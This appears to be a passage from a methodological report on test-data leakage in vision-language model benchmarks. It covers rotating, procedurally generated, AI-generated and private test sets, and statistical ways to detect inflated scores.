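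Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed, and the best models on the old test tended to lose the least. This is evidence against the common worry that years of tuning on the old test had produced models that were good only at that test, because the newest and highest-scoring models should then have lost the most.

The large fall does not necessarily mean that all the models had adapted to the old images, because the rule for choosing pictures was enough to move scores by about 14 points. The researchers also made two other versions, which differed only in how pictures were chosen from the candidates. For each picture, they calculated the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it showed the category. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on the version that matched the original test on this measure, and rose by about 2 on a version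 made from the pictures with the highest agreement.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that matching the Flickr pictures to ImageNet by votes had unintentionally made the new set harder. Only about ten people had judged each picture, so the measured agreement was partly luck. The Flickr candidates were also generally less clear than the pictures already in ImageNet. A Flickr picture that seven out of ten people accepted was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same result to be a poor picture with lucky votes. After correcting for this, the team could explain about 8 of the 11.7 points, leaving about 3.6, give or take 1.5.

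A rotating benchmark repeats this experiment with every update. If scores fall, the cause may be leakage in the old version, but it may also be a small difference in how the program filters pictures. The ImageNet case suggests that the filtering difference can easily have the larger effect.

The new version of MMBench shows how hard it is to match the original in every respect. Liu and colleagues balanced the number of items per task and kept the same number of answer options, but the questions about spatial relations use 36 direction labels, compared with 18 in the original. Across six models, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.83. With so few models, swapping three pairs of neighbours would be enough to produce that figure. For individual skills, the correlation was only 0.43, so the new version preserves overall rankings much better than a model's profile of strengths.

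### Linking one version to the next

School examiners have the same problem because each year's paper has new questions. One of their solutions is to repeat a few questions, called anchor items, in every version.

Suppose last year's models scored 70% on every part of a benchmark. This year's models score 75% on the anchor items and 68% on the new ones. This suggests that the models have improved by 5 points and that the new items are 7 points harder. Without the anchor items, the models would seem to have got slightly worse.

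This works only if the anchor items stay secret. If this year's models trained on them, the 75% could be inflated, and the new items might be no harder than the old ones. A rotating benchmark is supposed to avoid repeating items, so its maintainers have to keep the anchors few and unpublished.

LiveXiv never repeats a question and uses the models themselves as the link. With each new version, Shabtay and colleagues retest a few older models and estimate how the others would have done. They use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

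probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(skill − difficulty)</sup>)

If a model's skill equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its skill is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The program already has an estimate of each older model's skill. It uses the retested models' answers to estimate how difficult the new questions are, then predicts the scores of the models it didn't retest. It gives priority to retesting models with about a 50% chance on questions of varying difficulty, because an answer reveals little when it was almost certain to be right or wrong.

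Retesting three to five of the 19 models was usually enough to predict the overall scores and rankings well. Predictions were also accurate from the 2010 papers to recent ones. The method saves money and can estimate a score for a model that its developer has withdrawn.

However, the formula can hide leakage because it assumes that a model's skill stays the same from one version of the test to the next. If the retested models had trained on the old version, they would do worse on the new one. The program would then treat the new questions as harder and adjust for the difference, which would hide the inflation in the old scores. At least some of the retested models should therefore have training data that is open to inspection.

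### How many items it takes to notice inflation

Even if two versions are equally difficult, chance makes their scores differ. Take two versions with 500 items each and a model that scores about 70%. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is:

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

Score differences of up to about 5.7 points between the two versions are compatible with chance at the usual 95% level. If leakage had inflated the old score by 3 points, the comparison would detect it less than one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,700 items in each version.

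As in comparisons of leaked and clean images, a second model with clean training data helps rule out a difference in difficulty but adds its own random variation. If both models score 70% and exactly one of them is right on 30% of the items, the standard error rises to about 3.5 points.

For measuring leakage, the number of separate objects or scenes matters more than the number of questions. LiveXiv's 16,328 questions come from 250 papers, about 65 per paper, and a model that misreads one chart may get several questions wrong. Even a correlation of 0.05 between answers about the same paper would reduce the effective number of questions to about 3,900. The same applies to questions about a hundred renders of one office chair.

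### Reporting each dataset separately

A benchmark that can use several source datasets could also test a model on all of them. The differences between datasets may then be more informative than the average. In this invented example, two models take the same test on four datasets:

| Source dataset | Model A | Model B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 70% | 2 |
| Second | 68% | 67% | 1 |
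| Third | 81% | 69% | 12 |
| Fourth | 66% | 65% | 1 |

Model A leads by 4 points on average, but by just over 1 point without the third dataset. Its developer may have trained it on that dataset or, legitimately, on similar but separate material. Either way, a reader who needs a model for a different kind of scene shouldn't count on a 4-point advantage. The comparison takes little work, since difficulty affects both models equally within each dataset. It fails if both models trained on the same datasets, because their scores would then rise together.

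### Choosing the dataset that flatters the model

When users can choose the dataset, a developer could run the benchmark on ten datasets and publish only the best result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on all ten, with 500 items in each. The best score would still be about 73% on average, by chance alone.

Real datasets also differ, so the gain could be larger. LiveXiv's first version covers ten scientific fields. On figure questions, Qwen2-VL scored higher than InternVL2-8B overall (66.6% to 62.3%), but InternVL2-8B was slightly ahead on robotics papers (65.3% to 64.6%). A developer who reported only the robotics results could truthfully say that InternVL2-8B scored higher.

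Zhang and colleagues showed how easy it is to find favourable or unfavourable tasks within one program. For each type of question, they used up to 300 trial questions per model to search for the tasks it did worst on. They combined these tasks into a benchmark on which models scored 10 to 30 points lower than on a random selection. GPT-4o also did much worse, though the team hadn't used it in the search. Looking for weaknesses is a good use of such a tool, but the same search could also find a model's easiest tasks.

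Edited benchmarks also leave room to choose which version to report. On MM-Vet, a test with free-form answers, GPT-4o scored 73.9% on the original items, 43.7% on the hardest combination of Yang and colleagues' edits, and 77.2% on the easiest. A paper could report any of the three as a result on a version of MM-Vet.

The choice of models used to build the test may also affect the results. In the standard version of MMBench-Live, Qwen2.5-VL came first with 83.1% and Qwen3-VL third with 80.4%. The team then rebuilt the benchmark, using Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL to describe the tasks and collect the pictures. In that version, Qwen3-VL came first with 82.5%. This may be a coincidence, but a model could well do better on pictures it helped select.

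Letting users choose the dataset is a problem when the person choosing also benefits from a high score. It is much less of a problem when someone is choosing a model for their own use. A furniture company that tests five models on its own catalogue wants to know which one works best on that catalogue, so it gains nothing from picking a dataset that inflates the scores.

### Who should pick

Fixing the datasets in advance prevents developers from choosing them after seeing the results. It also makes scores comparable, since every model is tested on the same data. But it gives developers time to train on those datasets, deliberately or not, so it offers the least protection against leakage.

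A random draw prevents anyone from choosing the test data, provided that it happens after the developer has finished the model and that nobody can draw again. The benchmark's creators could publish their code in advance and take the random seed from a later public lottery, so that anyone could confirm the result. The rules would have to allow only one draw per model. A developer who could submit ten nearly identical models and publish only the best result would in effect be choosing the test data again. Draws also differ in difficulty, so models being compared should be tested on the same draw. A draw from public datasets is still subject to *m* ÷ *K*.

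Unlike the other two, an independent tester can look for material that the model is unlikely to have trained on, such as private collections and datasets that aren't on any published list. The tester can also search for duplicates before the test. But other people have to trust the tester's judgement, and testers have preferences too. If the tester keeps the items secret, nobody else can check the result.

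The three approaches can be combined. A tester could publish the list of eligible datasets, the filters, the question templates and the exact instructions to the models, then draw several datasets at random once the models are final, and report every score. Fixing the instructions matters because Zhang and colleagues found that rewording them could change a model's accuracy by more than 40%. This would prevent most selective reporting but do less about leakage, because a developer can still train on every dataset on a public list.

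## Newly captured, generated and private test material

Benchmark authors can also avoid public datasets. They can photograph or scan new objects, write a program that builds the stimuli, generate them with an AI model, or keep the test secret. All of these take more work than reusing a dataset, and the protection against leakage usually weakens once other people have the test.

### New photographs and scans

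*ObjectNet*, a 2019 object recognition test, consists entirely of photographs that crowdworkers took for it. The backgrounds, rotations and camera angles were random, so a chair might be lying on its side in an unlikely place. Object detectors did 40–45% worse on these photographs than on other benchmarks.

That drop doesn't measure leakage, because the pictures were deliberately unusual as well as new, like SpatialArena's pictures from tilted cameras.

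Like live benchmarks, newly captured photographs prevent leakage only for models trained before their release. If a team publishes photographs of 500 chairs in June, with the answers, a model whose training data ends that December may have trained on all of them. Even a model trained before June may have seen the same chairs, since the web may contain many other pictures of them.

ObjectNet's licence is meant to extend this protection. The dataset has no training set, and the licence forbids tuning a model's parameters on the images. Anyone who posts one of the images on the web must keep its one-pixel red border, which presumably helps developers recognise stray copies. One download page also asks users for their contact details, which would stop an ordinary web crawler. A developer who ignores the terms could still train on the images.

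Capturing new test material is expensive because people have to collect it and check it. In an interview published by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, ObjectNet's creators said the hardest part was designing the collection and making sure crowdworkers didn't game the system. Scanning rooms takes even longer than collecting photographs, as ObjectNet did.

### Programs that build the stimuli

In procedural generation, a program builds each stimulus from rules and works out the correct answer from the same data. Take a test about figures made of cubes. The program could work like this:

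1. It puts one cube on a grid and adds others one at a time until there are 10 to 15. Each new cube must touch the figure and rest on the ground or on another cube.
2. It renders the figure from two opposite sides, looking down at an angle, so that most cubes hidden in one picture are visible in the other.
3. It generates several hundred other figures and compares their outlines with the original's. If one has nearly the same outline in both pictures but a different shape, the question could have two right answers, and the program discards the original.
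4. It removes each cube in turn. If the outlines barely change, nobody could tell that the cube was there, and the program discards the figure.
5. It calculates the answers from the grid, such as the number of cubes or whether the figure would fit into a box.

The checks need as much care as the figures. A cube hidden in both pictures could still affect the outline slightly, so it would pass the fourth step, but nobody could answer a question about its colour from the pictures. The program also has to vary the answers, or models can learn to guess them, as they did on VSI-Bench.

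In *ShapeCodeBench* (2026), models write code to redraw pictures of simple shapes. The benchmark generates these pictures from a random seed, which is a single whole number. It saves the seed with each picture, along with the correct code and the rendering settings. Another researcher can reuse the seed to repeat the test exactly, or choose a new one to make a fresh version of similar difficulty.

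### New numbers in old exam questions

*DynaSolidGeo* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses random seeds to generate new versions of existing questions. Its 503 solid-geometry problems come from Chinese university entrance exams, international competitions and training books, and each has two programs. One fills in new side lengths, corner labels and other values and calculates the new answer. The other draws the figure from a random camera angle. The seeds 0, 1 and 2 gave three versions of each problem, or 1,509 items.

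Models scored lower on the new versions than on the original problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 20.4 points to 32.7%, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 17.6 points to 33.1%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of contamination and memorisation.

Either memorised exam answers or harder questions would cause such a drop. Exam writers usually choose numbers that work out neatly and draw the figure from an angle that shows the important edges. Randomising the values and camera angle can remove both advantages. A useful control would be to test models on original and randomised versions of newly written exam problems, which no model can have memorised. The drop on those would show how much harder randomisation makes a problem.

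A new seed also doesn't change how a problem is solved, so a model that has learned to solve one of the 503 problems can use the same steps on every version of it.

### Training on a public generator

Publishing the generator makes a test easy to repeat, but it also lets developers produce as much training material as they want. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026), a set of visual puzzles, has a published seed of 42, so anyone can recreate the released puzzles, including someone assembling a training set. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a generator that imitates the 400 puzzles of a well-known public benchmark as closely as possible. The generator is open source, so companies can also use it to make training data.

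A tester can publish the code and keep the seed secret until after the test. Suppose the seed for each item can be any of about 4.3 billion numbers and a developer has generated a million training items. The chance that the developer used a given test item's seed is then:

1,000,000 ÷ 4,300,000,000 ≈ 1 in 4,300

Different seeds can produce the same figure. Five cubes, for example, can form only 29 different shapes, even if mirror images count separately. Two large sets from the same generator will therefore share many of their smallest figures, though usually shown from different camera angles.

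Even if the seed is secret, developers can also use a public generator to train a model on the same kind of task. The VSI-Bench experiment showed that training on a benchmark's question templates can raise scores even when the test material is new.

If the cubes are meant to test general spatial ability, the resulting score will probably be too high. Testers could guard against this by also keeping some of the generator's rules secret, such as those for a family of shapes that the public version never produces.

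### Control and realism

For *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) built simple figures from five to nine cubes in straight segments with occasional branches. They kept only figures that extend in all three directions and aren't mirror-symmetric. Each item shows two pictures, and the task is to tell whether the second shows the same figure from another angle or its mirror image. Because the researchers controlled the camera through software, they could make the task harder step by step while keeping everything else the same.

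They also made a more realistic version in Blender, with three to six pieces of fruit on a table. They tested four families of image encoders by training a small classifier on the encoders' output for 20,000 pairs of pictures per task. When both pictures were taken from the same height, the early or middle layers of most encoders retained enough information to solve the task, for both cubes and fruit. When the camera could also move up or down, only the largest DINOv3 encoder had any success with the cubes. The camera's movement seems to have mattered more than realism in this experiment.

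Other tests may depend more on realism. A model that handles plain cubes may struggle with the clutter, shadows and worn furniture in a photographed room. *Task Me Anything* found that results on rendered tabletops correlate with results on real photographs. The correlation is high enough to make rendered tests useful, but too low for them to replace photographs when a user is choosing between two similar models.

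Most of the work in procedural generation comes at the start. Wu and colleagues needed mathematicians to turn each problem into a formula and programmers to draw it, but producing further versions took almost no effort.

### Images and meshes from AI models

Image and 3D generators can make realistic pictures and meshes without a photographer or designer. These new files may still repeat existing content, since some 3D generators copy their training shapes. A new file can also start from public material, like the videos in RoboGaze.

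Suppose 3% of a generator's meshes are near-copies of meshes in its training data, and the tested model trained on 60% of those originals. Then 1.8% of the test has leaked. If leakage raised accuracy on those items by 14 points, the most that OpenCLIP's gap on ImageNet might suggest, it would inflate the overall score by about 0.25 points. Some categories and prompts could produce far more copies, so benchmark developers should still search the generator's training data for matches. They can't do this with a commercial generator whose training data is private.

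Wrong answers are probably a bigger problem in generated pictures. If the prompt asks for three cups behind a vase, the generator may draw four, and the benchmark's answer will be wrong. Human checks can catch such mistakes, but Park and colleagues discarded many of their edited pictures after such checks. Meshes have an advantage because a program can render a generated mesh and calculate distances from its actual shape. Benchmark developers also have to save the finished files, since a company may change or withdraw the generator.

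*RFW-A* (2026) combines procedural generation and AI generation to make about 400,000 models of objects with moving parts. An AI agent writes a program for each category of object. Given a seed, the program selects components and some dimensions, works out the remaining dimensions and assembles the mesh, with no further help from AI. It also records the source of every reused component, which makes copying easier to trace than with a generator that produces the mesh directly. However, each category can vary only as much as its program allows.

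### Keeping the test private

Benchmark creators can keep any kind of test material private. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) classifies benchmarks as fully public, public without the answers, available to researchers on request, or closed. Withholding only the answers does little to prevent stimulus-only leakage, because model developers can still download the images and train on them.

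Private test items are safest when developers upload their models to an isolated server, so that the items never leave it. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests based on microscope slides, recommends this arrangement and a limit on the number of submissions. Without a limit, a developer could resubmit the same answers with one changed each time and learn from the score whether the change was right.

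Companies are unlikely to upload their most valuable models to someone else's server, so testers usually have to send the images and questions to the company's own service. The company then has a copy. Having that copy doesn't affect the first test, but the company could train a later model on the items, so a private set becomes less private each time a tester uses it on another company's model.

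*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes the precautions Meta takes with a private test. The benchmark has 820 original problems, 229 of which include images or PDFs. Meta has published 615 and keeps the other 205 in a database that only the core evaluation team can open. It publishes only overall and category scores for the private problems, so that nobody can reconstruct the problems from individual results. Problem writers were not allowed to use language models in their writing, which also keeps drafts out of chatbot logs.

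GIM uses other companies' models as judges, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. A judge needs the correct answer or the marking criteria, so these companies receive that material as well as the questions. Patel and colleagues use services whose terms forbid training on the data, but outsiders have to trust that the companies keep to those terms. Running an open model as the judge on the tester's own computers would avoid this risk.

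Private tests also take a lot of work to replace. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours of work, and the whole set took some 9,000. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a public set, a private test of 500 questions and a reserve of 672 that will replace the private test if it leaks. Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, but publishing part of a test gives them a sample to inspect.

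### Comparing the public and private parts

A benchmark with both parts can provide evidence of leakage. If a model trained on the public questions, its public score should rise while its private score stays about the same. The two parts may also differ in difficulty, so:

public score − private score = difference in difficulty + difference in inflation

*MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs can interpret biomedical images, from X-rays to microscope pictures. Its hard set has 3,162 public and 9,303 private questions, all without answer options. The paper reports public and private scores for nine current models.

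| Model | Public | Private | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.0% | 33.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.8% | 30.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 29.8% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.8% | 27.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 24.8% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.1% | 23.8% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.4% | 21.8% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.7% | 17.4% | 2.3 |

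Every model scored lower on the private part, by 3.3 points on average. If the questions are independent, chance could explain a difference of up to about 2 points for a single model. But the private part also includes images from sources with licensing restrictions, and D'Cunha and colleagues warn that the two parts differ in composition. The simplest explanation is that the private questions are slightly harder for all models.

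Changes between related models are more informative, because the difference in difficulty between the public and private parts largely cancels out. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 5.0 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on both parts, as we would expect from a real improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Opus 5 by 9.1 points on the public part but only 6.6 on the private one. Training on the public questions could produce that pattern, but the 2.5-point gap is close to what chance could explain, and one such gap among nine models isn't surprising.

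The comparison also can't detect most image leakage. D'Cunha and colleagues took their images mostly from public datasets, but avoided ones that developers often use to train medical models. If a model trained on images from both parts, both scores could rise equally without changing the difference.

GIM has a better starting point, because Meta tested the models before publishing any of the problems. The results therefore show how much the public and private scores differ when no model can have trained on either set of problems. Across 47 combinations of model and settings, the two scores had a correlation of about 0.97. The median difference was 0.13 on an ability scale where the models span roughly 3 units, and 5% of the differences were larger than about 0.45.

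Patel and colleagues plan to review any future model whose two scores differ by more than twice the standard error. This rule may be too strict. The limit would be about 0.12 if their published margins of error grow in the usual way as the number of problems falls. More than half of the clean results exceed that. Comparing a new model's difference with the range among the clean models would cause fewer false alarms.

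The gap between public and private test scores can vary by company even when nobody has shown leakage. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, found gaps of −0.8 to +9.6 points between 500 public and 500 private tasks. The gap averaged +8.4 points for OpenAI's models and +3.8 for open models. The paper treats this as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination, because it tested few models from each group.

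### Combining and comparing the options

These methods work well together. A team could photograph new rooms, keep a random half of the rooms private and test current models on both halves before publishing anything. For a procedural test, the private part could be a seed and a few rules, which are much easier to replace than photographs.

In the table, comparability means how fairly the scores of different models can be compared, including models tested at different times. Reproducibility means how easily someone else can repeat the test.

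| Option | Novelty | Realism | Comparability | Reproducibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capture | High for models trained before release; objects may be familiar | High | Good while the set stays the same, but later models may have trained on it | High once published | High for every item |
| Procedural generation | New items at any time, but developers can practise on a public generator | Usually low | Good with the same seed and program version | High with the code and seed | High at first, then very low |
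| AI-generated images or meshes | Mostly high, but the generator may copy public material | Medium to high, with mistakes | Good if all models receive the same files | High only if the authors save the files | Low to generate, higher to check |
| Private test set | High for the questions until a company receives them; images may be public | Depends on the material | Good if one tester runs every model the same way | Low for outsiders | High, including replacement and secure testing |
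| Rotation | High for models trained before each new version | Depends on the source | Needs repeated items or retested models to link versions | Good if old versions remain available | Recurring; low if automated |
| User-selectable dataset | High only if the model hasn't trained on the chosen dataset | Can match the user's own needs | Low unless all models take the same test | Good with a full record and access to the dataset | Low for labelled data, higher otherwise |
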